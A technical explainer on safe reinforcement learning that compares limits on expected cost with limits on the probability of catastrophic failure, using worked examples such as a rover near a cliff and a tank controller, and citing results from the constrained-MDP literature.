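# When a limit on expected cost bounds the probability of catastrophic failure

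## What is an expected-cost limit, and how does it differ from a limit on failure probability?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some kind of harm within bounds. Researchers usually express this requirement as a limit on expected cost. They assign a numerical cost to undesirable behaviour and require that the total cost of a run, averaged over many runs, stay below a set number. People who fear a catastrophe, such as a crashed spacecraft or a blackout, tend to want a small probability that it happens at all. The two requirements coincide only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, a limit on expected cost can leave much more risk than one would expect from the number, or much less.

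### The model and the cost limit

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may be random. For example, in a given state the agent might brake with probability 0.9 and coast with probability 0.1.

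Following a policy from a starting state s₀ produces a run of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, up to a last step T, the horizon. Since both the system and the policy can be random, the same policy can produce different runs, so any quantity summed over a run is a random number with an average and a spread.

A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a cost c(s, a), a number of zero or more for each state and action. The policy must now earn as much expected reward as it can while satisfying

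E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d,

or E[Σ c] ≤ d for short. E stands for the average over all the runs the policy could produce, and d is the cost limit, which the designer picks. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this plain sum over a fixed number of steps. Many other researchers shrink later costs by a discount factor, which changes what d means.

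An expected-cost limit is the usual form of safety constraint in safe reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs and assumes an expected total cost unless it states otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists more than twenty algorithms for the expected-total form and four for a direct limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state.

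Expected-cost limits are popular because expected reward and expected cost are both averages of sums over steps, which lets a designer combine them. The designer picks a weight λ, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step, and solves the resulting ordinary MDP. If that policy's average cost is above d, the designer raises λ; if it is below d, the designer lowers λ. A more direct method works for a small system with known transition probabilities. If x(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, then expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the x's. The problem is then a linear program, as Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, and standard software can solve it.

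### Failure as an event

A limit on the probability of catastrophe starts from a different object. The failure set F contains the states that count as catastrophic failure. Among the examples that Kushwaha and colleagues collect are a legged robot lying on the ground, the death of a patient and an investor's wealth below the bankruptcy line. The first failure time τ is the first step at which the system is in F:

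τ = the smallest t with s_t in F, and τ = ∞ if there is no such t.

The failure probability over the horizon T is P(τ ≤ T), and over unlimited time it is P(τ < ∞). A longer horizon can only raise it, because a run that has failed by step 100 has also failed by step 200. The chance constraint is the requirement

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ δ,

where δ is the acceptable risk, say 0.001. Note the units. The cost limit d is an amount of cost and can be any positive number, while δ is a probability.

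Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, state the chance constraint as a requirement that the system stay in a safe set at every step from 0 to T with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the same requirement, with F as everything outside the safe set. Control theorists often use the term "exit time" instead of "failure time". In *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), the exit time is the end of the horizon if the system has not left the safe set by then, so it is always finite.

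"Chance constraint" is also used more broadly. Lu and Yi limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. This becomes a limit on failure probability when only states in F have nonzero cost and the threshold is zero.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for scuffing a box and 1,000 for running into a person. A steady policy scuffs exactly one box in every run and never hits anyone. A rare-disaster policy never scuffs a box, but in one run out of 1,000 it hits a person. The steady policy's expected cost is 1, and the rare-disaster policy's is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Both policies therefore satisfy any expected-cost limit d of 1 or more and violate any lower limit.

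A chance constraint distinguishes the two policies, but which one passes depends on the failure set F. If F contains only collisions with people, the failure probability is 0 for the steady policy and 0.1% for the rare-disaster policy. If F also includes scuffed boxes, the steady policy's failure probability rises to 100%, while the rare-disaster policy's stays at 0.1%. Both policies have an expected cost of 1 in either case.

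Researchers have raised both problems in the example. Chen and colleagues object that a cumulative limit can allow a safety violation in every run, provided the violations are small enough in total. The problem setup of *SteinGate* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a large number of safe runs can mask rare catastrophic ones. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds that a policy can stay within its expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour within a run.

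Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well under the limit of 25 that their benchmark tasks use, although one run in ten has a cost of four times the limit. They add that the usual training method adjusts the penalty weight λ using only the gap between the average cost and the limit d. Two policies with the same average cost therefore receive the same correction, however bad their worst runs are. Sampling makes this worse for the rare-disaster policy, because a batch of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no accident, and its average cost is then 0.

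Limiting the average cost treats the steady policy and the rare-disaster policy alike. This is reasonable if the costs measure real losses in a common unit and whoever bears those losses is indifferent between losing 1 for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000. It is harder to justify if someone chose the figure of 1,000 only because the software needed a number. It can't be justified if no number of intact boxes could make up for hitting a person, which is roughly what people mean when they call an outcome catastrophic.

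### What the average does guarantee

An expected cost still carries some information about probabilities. Write C for the total cost of a run. Since C is never negative, for any amount a > 0

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

This is Markov's inequality. In every run, C is at least a × 1{C ≥ a}, where 1{C ≥ a} equals 1 if C ≥ a and 0 otherwise, so taking averages and dividing by a gives the result. The proof assumes only that costs are non-negative. If the agent could receive negative costs for good behaviour, they could offset the costs of disasters and the bound would fail.

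The bound is informative only when a is larger than the expected cost. Otherwise the right-hand side is at least 1, so the inequality holds for any probability. If the expected cost is 25, the most that Tetteh and Fleming's limit allows, the inequality gives at most a 25% chance of a total of 100 or more, but it doesn't limit the chance of a total of 1 or more. The bound can also be exact. Their example policy has an average cost of 10, so the bound on P(C ≥ 100) is 10%, which is how often that policy costs 100. The bound is also exact for the rare-disaster policy at a = 1,000. The inequality therefore can't be improved in general without further facts about the system.

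For catastrophes it yields a usable rule. If every run that contains a failure costs at least a, then a policy that meets the cost limit d has

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ d / a.

A limit of 25 guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.1% only if each failure costs at least 25,000. A policy can also have a failure probability far below d / a and still exceed the cost limit, because scuffed boxes add to its expected cost.

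### Other limits in use

Limits on expected cost and on failure probability are two members of a larger family. Wachi and colleagues sort the common formulations into seven:

| Formulation | What the policy must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average total cost of a run is at most the limit |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | The same, with a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state |
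| Joint chance constraint | The probability of entering an unsafe state at any step is at most the limit |
| Expected cost at each step | The average cost at every single step is at most that step's limit |
| Almost-sure total cost | The total cost is at most the limit with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | Every step's cost is at most the limit with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, varying limit | The same, with a limit that can change from step to step |

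A "joint" constraint covers all the steps together, so it is the same as the chance constraint P(τ ≤ T) ≤ δ. Wachi and colleagues prove that, without discounting, a policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ also keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below δ. Their proof adds up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, and Markov's inequality with a = 1 gives the same bound. The converse is false, because a policy may rarely fail but stay in an unsafe state for a long time when it does. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares the cumulative and probabilistic constraints for robots and also concludes that a well-chosen cost can make the cumulative constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

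In their closing discussion, Wachi and colleagues group the joint chance constraint, which limits a probability, with the limits on averages. The grouping makes sense because P(τ ≤ T) is the average of a number that equals 1 in runs with a failure and 0 in all others. That number is awkward to write as a sum of step-by-step costs, because whether a given step brings the *first* failure depends on what happened earlier in the run.

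This is also why direct limits on failure probability are harder to work with. Lu and Yi explain that the set of policies satisfying such a limit is generally not convex, so a blend of two acceptable policies need not be acceptable, and the problem can no longer be solved as a linear program. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers used cumulative costs instead because they had no formula for how the failure probability changes as the policy changes, which most learning algorithms need. Chen and colleagues have since supplied such formulas. Lu and Yi argue that the computational difficulty need not mean that an agent requires much more data. Their bounds on the number of samples match up to logarithmic factors, although they assume a solver that can perform the hard step of finding the best policy within the constraint.

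### A controller that fails once in 10,000 steps

The simplest system with a failure in it has two states, working and failed. Let a controller start in the working state at step 0 and, at each later step, fail with probability 0.0001 if it has not failed already. It survives one step with probability 0.9999 and T steps in a row with probability 0.9999 multiplied by itself T times, so

P(τ ≤ T) = 1 − 0.9999^T.

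| Horizon T | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 9.5% |
| 10,000 steps | 63% |
| 100,000 steps | 99.995% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The average time to failure is 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000 steps, but half of all runs fail by about step 6,930. How long this takes depends on the length of a step. A controller that acts ten times a second has a 63% chance of having failed in under 17 minutes, while one that acts once a day takes 27 years to reach the same probability. A failure probability is close to useless unless it comes with both a horizon and the length of a step.

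The table also shows how quickly a chance constraint tightens the per-step limit as the number of steps grows. Keeping the failure probability at 1% over 1,000 steps requires a per-step probability of about 0.00001, a tenth of the controller's. Over 10,000 steps, it requires about 0.000001, a hundredth of the controller's.

With any fixed per-step failure probability above zero, the chance of surviving T steps shrinks towards zero as T grows. To have any chance of running forever without failure, the controller would have to become safer quickly as it runs. If its per-step risk halved after every 10,000 steps, some runs would never fail, but about 86% would still end in failure.

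## When does expected cost equal the failure probability exactly?

A limit on expected cost is exactly a limit on the failure probability if the costs of each run add up to 1 when the run contains a failure and to 0 when it doesn't. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, ensure this by ending the run at the first failure and assigning a cost of 1 at that point.

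### The proof

In their model a run can end in two ways. It can enter the failure set F, or it can enter a set G of harmless end states, such as a goal. They then add one artificial state, η, which means only that the run is over. From any state in F or G the system moves to η at the next step with certainty. It never leaves η, so η is an absorbing state. The cost of a transition from s to s′ is

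c(s, s′) = 1 if s is in F and s′ = η, and 0 otherwise.

For any run, the total undiscounted cost is C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … There are two cases.

1. The run never enters F. No transition starts in F, so every cost is 0 and C = 0.
2. The run enters F at the first failure time τ. Before step τ the system is outside F, so the costs are 0. At step τ it moves from F to η, which costs 1. After that it stays in η, which is not part of F, so all later costs are 0 and C = 1.

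C therefore equals 1 when τ is finite and 0 when it isn't, and

E[C] = 1 × P(τ < ∞) + 0 × P(τ = ∞) = P(τ < ∞).

This is their Proposition 4.1. The argument applies to each run separately and doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions, so the result holds for every policy, including random ones and ones with memory. It also holds for a finite horizon T, since the sum c₀ + … + c_T is 1 if τ ≤ T and 0 otherwise, which makes its expected value P(τ ≤ T). For costs in general, Markov's inequality gives only P(C ≥ 1) ≤ E[C], but here the two sides are equal because C is always 0 or 1.

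Placing the cost on leaving F, rather than on entering it, matters for a run that starts in F. Such a run never enters F, so its entry cost would be 0 although its failure probability is 1. It does have to leave F for η, so a cost on leaving gives the right answer. Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016) use an entry cost in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* and rule this case out by assuming that no run starts in an error state. In another version, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), the system passes through one unsafe state for a single step and then stays in a second, and only the first has a cost.

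### Computing the risk of a state

Since the cost is now an ordinary step-by-step cost, the failure probability obeys the same kind of recursion as any other expected total. Write ρ(s) for the failure probability from state s under a fixed policy, and P(s′ | s) for the probability that s′ comes next. Then

ρ(s) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s) × [c(s, s′) + ρ(s′)], with ρ(η) = 0.

The risk is 1 for a state in F and 0 for a state in G. In every other state the immediate cost is 0, so the risk is the average of the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

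Suppose a rover is on a narrow path with three positions. Beyond position 1 is a cliff, which is the failure state, and beyond position 3 is the rover's base, which is the goal. At each step the rover moves one position towards the base with probability 0.8 and slips one position towards the cliff with probability 0.2. With the two end states, the chain has five states, and the recursion gives

ρ(1) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ρ(2)
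ρ(2) = 0.2 × ρ(1) + 0.8 × ρ(3)
ρ(3) = 0.2 × ρ(2) + 0.8 × 0.

Substituting the expressions for ρ(1) and ρ(3) into the middle line gives ρ(2) = 0.04 + 0.16 ρ(2) + 0.16 ρ(2), so 0.68 ρ(2) = 0.04 and ρ(2) = 1/17, or about 5.9%. Then ρ(1) is about 24.7% and ρ(3) is about 1.2%.

A short calculation confirms the middle value. Two steps after starting at position 2, the rover has reached the base with probability 0.64, has fallen with probability 0.04, and is back at position 2 with probability 0.32. Returning to position 2 restarts the same process, so the chance of eventually falling is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64) = 1/17.

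The recursion also lets an agent learn to estimate risk from experience. Geibel and Wysotzki use a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward for each action in each state and updates the estimate after every observed step. Their agent keeps a parallel set of estimates for risk.

### The conditions

The equality depends on six conditions. The table shows the effect of violating each one in turn for the rover, whose failure probability from position 2 is 0.059.

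| Condition | How the example breaks it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure costs 1 once | The rover pays 1 at each of the steps 0 to 100 that it spends below the cliff | 5.8 |
| Failure is permanent, or only the first failure costs anything | A crane puts the rover back at position 2 after each fall, and every fall costs 1 | 0.063 |
| Nothing else has a cost | Each move also costs 0.01 | 0.088 |
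| No discounting | The discount factor is 0.9 | 0.044 |
| The sum covers the whole period | The sum stops after step 2 | 0.040 |
| The limit applies to a stated starting state | The designer averages over starts from all three positions | 0.106 |

Repeated charges, repeated failures and unrelated costs all raise the expected cost above the failure probability, so a cost limit may exclude policies that are safe enough. Discounting and a short horizon lower the expected cost, so policies that are too dangerous can pass. Averaging over starting positions can also hide danger. The rover's policy would meet an 11% limit on the average, although a rover that starts next to the cliff falls about a quarter of the time. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore apply their limit separately to every starting state they care about.

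Permanent failure matters only because it prevents the cost from being counted more than once. The planner in *Vulcan* (2018) ends the mission at the first failure, and a footnote explains that this isn't strictly necessary but avoids having to decide how an agent should act after failing. If the system continues after a failure, its state needs a flag recording that failure has occurred, as *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) and *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) point out.

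Negative costs break the condition that only failure has a cost. If reaching the base had a cost of −0.05, the rover's expected cost would fall from 0.059 to 0.012, but its chance of going over the cliff would stay the same. Negative costs cause no problem if they add up to the same amount in every run. Mestres and colleagues subtract δ/(T + 1) from the cost at each of the T + 1 steps, where δ is the acceptable risk. Without discounting, this lowers every run's total by δ, so the cost limit drops from δ to 0 and nothing else changes.

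The cost of a failure doesn't have to be 1. If it is K, then C is either 0 or K, and

E[C] = K × P(τ < ∞).

Under the six conditions, a limit of d on expected cost is the same requirement as a limit of d / K on the failure probability, where K is the cost of a failure. For example, if a failure costs 25,000, a policy meets a cost limit of 25 exactly when its failure probability is 0.1% or less.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information*, derive the same formula differently. Let P_t be the probability that a structure has failed by step t. The expected failure cost from step t to t + 1 is K × (P_{t+1} − P_t). Without discounting, the intermediate probabilities cancel in the sum, leaving K times the final failure probability if the structure starts out intact. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou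 separate losses on arrival in a damaged state, such as the value of a collapsed structure, from losses that continue until repair, such as downtime. To obtain a failure probability, they set the continuing losses to 0, the loss on arrival to 1 and the discount factor to 1. They also note that the loss on arrival occurs once unless the system is restored and fails again.

The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues also equates expected cost with failure probability, but in a passage that doesn't state the conditions. It describes the expected cost as "essentially" the "(discounted)" probability of failure, and a few lines later it says that the cost "directly corresponds" to that probability. The survey's general formula for expected cost includes a discount factor, which the passage never sets to 1. The passage also doesn't require that the cost be incurred only once. For a legged robot, the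 survey assigns a cost of 1 whenever the next state is a fallen one. A robot that falls and never gets up would incur this cost at every later step, and without discounting its expected total cost over unlimited time would be infinite. So even when failure is permanent, expected cost doesn't equal the failure probability unless something like the state η stops the cost from recurring.

### Turning a chance constraint into a cost limit

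The equality is mainly useful for turning the chance constraint P(τ < ∞) ≤ δ into the cost limit E[C] ≤ δ. The problem is then a constrained MDP, so any method for constrained MDPs applies. Dimitrova and colleagues treat limits on the probability of reaching an error state as a special case of limits on expected total cost.

*Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) uses the conversion to plan drone flights. The drone must visit a series of points, and a ground vehicle can recharge it along the way. At each point the planner chooses one of two speeds and decides whether to fly on or meet the vehicle first. It minimizes expected travel time, subject to a limit on the probability that the battery runs out. Battery use is random, and the state includes the remaining charge. Running out leads to a failure state with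 an entry cost of 1, and then to a terminal state. Shi and colleagues cite Geibel and Wysotzki's proposition for the equality between expected cost and failure probability. They then solve the problem as a linear program, because the failure probability is a weighted sum of the expected number of times the drone takes each action in each state.

This is consistent with Lu and Yi's point that chance constraints generally rule out linear programming, because their constraint concerns the total cost of a run, which the state doesn't normally record. The drone's state does record whether the battery has run out, so failure means reaching a particular state. One could treat Lu and Yi's problem the same way by adding the running total to the state, but the number of states could grow enormously.

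The best policy for the converted problem may need to make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Omidi and colleagues give an example in which an agent can wait or make an attempt. Each attempt has a 90% chance of changing nothing, and otherwise it ends in success or permanent failure. Suppose that 10% of the attempts that end in one or the other are failures, and that the risk limit is 9%. If an agent uses the same probabilities at every step and sometimes makes an attempt, it will eventually succeed or fail, and it fails 10% of the time. The only such policy within the limit is to wait forever, which never succeeds. If the agent instead chooses at random once, at the start, to keep trying with probability 0.9 or wait forever with probability 0.1, it fails 9% of the time and succeeds 81% of the time. Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap in success probability between the two kinds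 of policy can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points. The drone doesn't have this problem, because every flight ends with either a finished route or an empty battery.

The conversion also leaves the objective unchanged, and the objective can favour failure. Schmid and colleagues simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while using as little energy as possible. Under the standard formulation the robot sometimes gave up, since a failed run that uses little energy lowers the average. When the objective counted only the energy used in successful runs, the average for those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations. This required adding the energy used so far to the state. The drone problem's objective also favours failure, because a drone with an empty battery adds no more travel time.

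Dimitrova and colleagues know the transition probabilities only within a range, so they set each step's cost to the highest possible probability of failing at the next step. They then limit the largest total cost that any single path could reach. This total is never below the failure probability, but it can be far above it. The rover could slip back and forth between positions 1 and 2 any number of times, and each visit to position 1 would add 0.2 to the total. The largest total is therefore infinite, although the rover falls in only 5.9% of runs that start at position 2. Dimitrova and colleagues acknowledge that the method is conservative.

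### Why Geibel and Wysotzki limited risk instead of penalising failure

A simpler way to discourage failure is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever it happens. When the reward is the yield of a chemical plant that might explode, Geibel and Wysotzki thought it inappropriate to express an explosion in the same unit, especially if it could kill people. They also pointed out that the designer can't tell from the penalty how likely failure is. They wanted the designer to state an acceptable probability of failure, ω, and leave the rest to the algorithm.

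The algorithm still uses a weight ξ internally, looking for a policy that maximises ξ × (expected reward) − (failure probability). It starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, which shows whether the limit is achievable. It then raises ξ in small steps, learning a new policy each time, until the risk from some starting state exceeds ω. The weight ξ corresponds to the multiplier λ = 1/ξ in other constrained methods. For practical reasons, the algorithm searches only policies that always take the same action in the same state, so it can miss better policies that use randomness or memory.

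The first test used a 6 × 6 grid. Eleven cells along two adjacent edges were error states. One goal was close to the corner where those edges meet, and the other was in the opposite corner. The agent could move in four directions, but with probability 0.21 it went in one of the three directions it hadn't chosen. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, discounted by 0.9 per step, and entering an error state ended the run with no reward. The risk limit was 0.13 for every starting cell.

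The minimum-risk policy had a mean value of 0.442 over all starting cells, and it sometimes headed for the distant goal when the dangerous one was nearer. The policy that maximised value and ignored risk reached 0.46, but it exceeded the risk limit from two cells next to the error states. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that met the limit from every starting cell. Even the minimum-risk policy's mean value was only about 4% below the maximum.

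In this experiment they discounted the reward but not the risk. Learning with unequal discount factors can oscillate between policies, and they had no proof that it would converge, although here it did. They therefore also tried a discounted risk, for which they could guarantee convergence at any fixed ξ. Because discounting underestimates the true risk, they used the discounted risk only for learning and chose ξ by the undiscounted risk. This produced the same policy.

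In the discounted version, when reward and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. At ξ = 0.64 the penalty is about 1.56. A designer could have set this penalty by hand and obtained the same policy, but could not have known in advance that it corresponds to a risk limit of 13%.

In their larger experiment, the expected cost was exactly the failure probability because there was one starting state, no discounting and a single cost of 1 for failure. The experiment simulated a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller sets the tank's outflow at each of 16 steps and should keep it close to 0.8. The tank level starts at 0.4, and a run fails as soon as the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. The inflow is random, and its average falls from 1.8 at the start to 0.2 before rising to 1.2. If the outflow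 stayed at 0.8, average inflows would bring the level to 0.74 after four steps, just below the upper limit.

They compared two versions of their controller against an analytical method that Li and others published in 2002. The closed-loop version observes the tank level, while the open-loop version receives only the time and its own past actions. They trained each version ten times and tested every policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the mean total squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8, so lower is better.

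| Controller | Risk limit 20% | Risk limit 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and others (2002) | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Closed-loop | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Open-loop | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The closed-loop controller beat the analytical method at both limits, but the open-loop controller beat it only at the looser one. The open-loop controller's lowest risk was about 0.021 by its own estimate, whereas the closed-loop controller could keep the level within its range in every test run. A thousand test runs are enough to check a limit of 10%, but would be little use for a limit of one in 100,000.

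The tank also shows why a limit on the variance of reward can't replace a limit on failure. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets a perfect reward with no variance, however often the tank overflows. Geibel and Wysotzki ran a learning method with adjustable sensitivity to variability in reward, and it chose the constant outflow at every setting.

In the full version of the task, the concentrations of both substances also had to stay within set ranges, and the controller could influence them only through the outflow. The lowest failure probability the algorithm found was 0.062. At the first stage (ξ = 0), before the algorithm gave the reward any weight, a designer who wanted at most 5% would have learned that it had not met this limit. Geibel and Wysotzki thought that giving the controller more information, such as the inflow rates, would probably reduce the minimum.

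## What happens when the system can fail more than once?

Expected cost rose only from 0.059 to 0.063 when a crane put the rover back on its path after each fall, because a second fall was unlikely. Other systems fail more often or stay failed for longer. A blackout can last for hours, and a warehouse robot that has hit one person can hit another. For such systems, a limit on expected cost can be far stricter than the same limit on failure probability.

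Suppose every step in F costs 1. The total cost of a run is then its failure count N, the number of steps that the system spends in F. The average of a number that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

E[N] = P(s₀ in F) + P(s₁ in F) + … + P(s_T in F).

Runs without a failure add nothing to this average, so it also equals

E[N] = P(τ ≤ T) × E[N | τ ≤ T],

where the last factor is the average count among the runs that do fail. That factor is at least 1 and at most T + 1, the total number of steps. The failure probability therefore lies between E[N] / (T + 1) and E[N].

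The controller that fails with probability 0.0001 at each step has a 9.5% probability of failing at least once over 1,000 steps, whatever happens after a failure. The expected number of failures, however, depends on how soon someone puts it back into service.

| Time out of service after a failure | Expected count | Average count in runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 50 steps | 4.9 | 51 |
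| The rest of the run | 48 | 509 |

### Equal counts, unequal probabilities

Suppose one policy fails in 5% of runs and recovers after one step, while another fails in 0.1% of runs but stays failed for 50 steps. The expected number of failed steps per run is 0.05 for both (0.05 × 1 and 0.001 × 50). Both policies therefore satisfy a limit of 0.05 and violate any lower limit, although the first is fifty times as likely to fail.

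A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can favour the policy that is more likely to fail. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) compares a policy that fails early with probability 10% and a policy that fails only at the last step, with probability 20%. The early failure lasts three steps, so the first policy's expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3, against 0.2 for the second. A limit of 0.25 therefore accepts only the second policy. If the policies are otherwise equally good, a designer who penalises every unsafe step will also choose the second policy, however large the penalty.

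Setting the count limit to the target failure probability times the length of a failure works only if every failure lasts at least that long under every policy, for example because a repair takes that long. For a length of 50 steps, this is Markov's inequality with a = 50. Suppose the 50-step policy is already in use and the target failure probability is 0.1%. Each failure lasts 50 steps, so the limit would be 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. But the one-step policy also meets that limit, and it fails in 5% of runs.

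A limit of 1 or more on the expected number of failure steps does not bound the probability of failure below 1, because a policy that fails for exactly one step in every run has an expected count of 1 and so meets the limit.

Assigning a cost of 1 to each entry into F, instead of each step there, removes the effect of duration. If the 50-step policy never enters F twice in a run, its expected cost drops from 0.05 to 0.001, which is its failure probability. The expected cost is still at least the failure probability, as long as no run starts in F. The drawback is that staying in F adds no further cost.

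### Tightening the limit until it guarantees a probability

In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used the count to train an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities. The average share of time such an agent spends outside F is easier to handle than the failure probability, because it is an ordinary expected total reward, with a reward of 1/(T + 1) for each safe step.

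A failure probability of at most δ implies that the average share of unsafe time is also at most δ, but the converse is false. If each run has 1,000 steps, a 1% limit on unsafe time would allow ten unsafe steps in every run, so every run could fail. Their Theorem 1 shows that if the average share of unsafe time over steps 0 to T is at most δ/(T + 1), the failure probability over those steps is at most δ.

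The proof adds up the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, as Wachi and colleagues do for the count. By the union bound, the probability of being unsafe at any step is at most this sum. The sum is T + 1 times the average, so

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ (T + 1) × δ/(T + 1) = δ.

A limit this tight may rule out every policy. To guarantee that at least one policy meets it, Paternain and colleagues assume that some policy has a failure probability of at most δ/(T + 1) over the whole run. For a 1% target and 1,000 steps, that policy can fail in only about one run in 100,000. The assumption is stronger than necessary when failures are short, because a policy that fails for a single step in 1% of runs meets the limit exactly. It is close to necessary when failures start early and never end. A system that fails at step 1 and stays failed has 999 unsafe steps, so it meets the limit only if its failure probability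 is at most about 0.001%.

Standard methods can solve the tightened problem. The usual shortcut is to add a hand-tuned bonus for every safe step, but this has the drawback that Geibel and Wysotzki saw in penalties, and a large bonus can produce a policy that stays safe only by never attempting the task. Paternain and colleagues prove that the tightened problem has no duality gap if the agent can use any policy, so some bonus gives the same best value as the limit, and an algorithm can search for that bonus automatically. With neural networks, a small gap remains, which shrinks as the network's approximation improves. Paternain and colleagues also prove a discounted version of the theorem, which guarantees safety only up to a chosen time.

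### What the tighter limit costs

Chen and colleagues compare three limits, listed here from strictest to loosest:

1. The average share of unsafe time is at most δ/(T + 1).
2. The failure probability is at most δ.
3. The average share of unsafe time is at most δ.

Every policy that meets one of these limits also meets the next, so the best achievable reward can only rise down the list. If V_tight is the best reward under the strictest limit and V_prob the best under the chance constraint, then

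V_tight ≤ V_prob ≤ V_tight + λ × δT/(T + 1).

λ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the strictest limit starts to relax. Going from the strictest limit to the loosest raises the allowed share of unsafe time by δ − δ/(T + 1) = δT/(T + 1). Each further relaxation of the same size adds no more reward than the one before, so the total gain is at most λ times that amount. For example, if λ is 100 and δ is 5%, the strictest limit lowers the best reward by at most about 5 units when the run is long. The bound assumes that the agent can represent any rule for choosing actions from the current state.

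Reducing δ doesn't always reduce the bound, because λ usually grows when the limit gets harder to meet. In a simulated navigation task with five obstacles and 20 steps, the bound shrank as the required safety rose, but it didn't shrink noticeably in a version with one large obstacle, 100 steps and a cruder type of policy.

These two tasks also provide the best evidence on how much return is lost by penalizing unsafe time instead of failure probability. Chen and colleagues trained policies for both versions with a range of fixed weights on safety, and tested each policy on 500 runs. In both tasks, the failure-probability version earned a higher average return at the same share of collision-free runs.

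Their other experiments compare policies that differ in both safety and return. In a lunar lander simulation, a run was safe if the lander's speed stayed below 0.9 throughout, and the target was for 95% of runs to be safe. The other two tasks come from the benchmark Safety Gym, where a simulated robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

| Task and measure | No limit | Limit on unsafe time | Limit on failure probability |
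|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, safe runs | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Point robot, safety | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| Point robot, return | 14.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Car robot, safety | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| Car robot, return | 17.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 |

The lander's 89.0% can't be the result of excessive caution, because a policy that met the tightened limit would have been safe in at least 95% of runs. Either training missed the limit or the limit was looser. In Safety Gym, the two constrained columns also come from different learning algorithms, which could explain part of the difference. The point robot's two returns are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard deviation of about 6. The gap is larger for the car robot, with almost twice the return and higher safety, but the unsafe-time version varied widely between training runs.

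Working with the failure probability directly makes learning noisier. Under a chance constraint, the credit for an action depends on the whole run, because a single unsafe step anywhere makes the run a failure, whereas under a count limit it depends only on what happens after the action. In the simpler of Chen and colleagues' two formulas, a run with any unsafe step contributes nothing to the safety part of the update. Their improved formula estimates the probability of staying safe from the next step on, so a run still contributes up to its first failure. On the lander, training with the simpler formula produced 93.3% safe runs, and training with the improved one produced 95.3%.

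### The failure flag

A designer can also get the exact failure probability without ending the run at the first failure by adding a failure flag to the state. The flag starts at "no" and switches permanently to "yes" when the system first enters F. The run incurs a cost of 1 when the flag switches and no other cost. The proof for permanent failure then applies to any run that starts outside F, so the expected cost is P(τ ≤ T) no matter how often the system fails afterwards.

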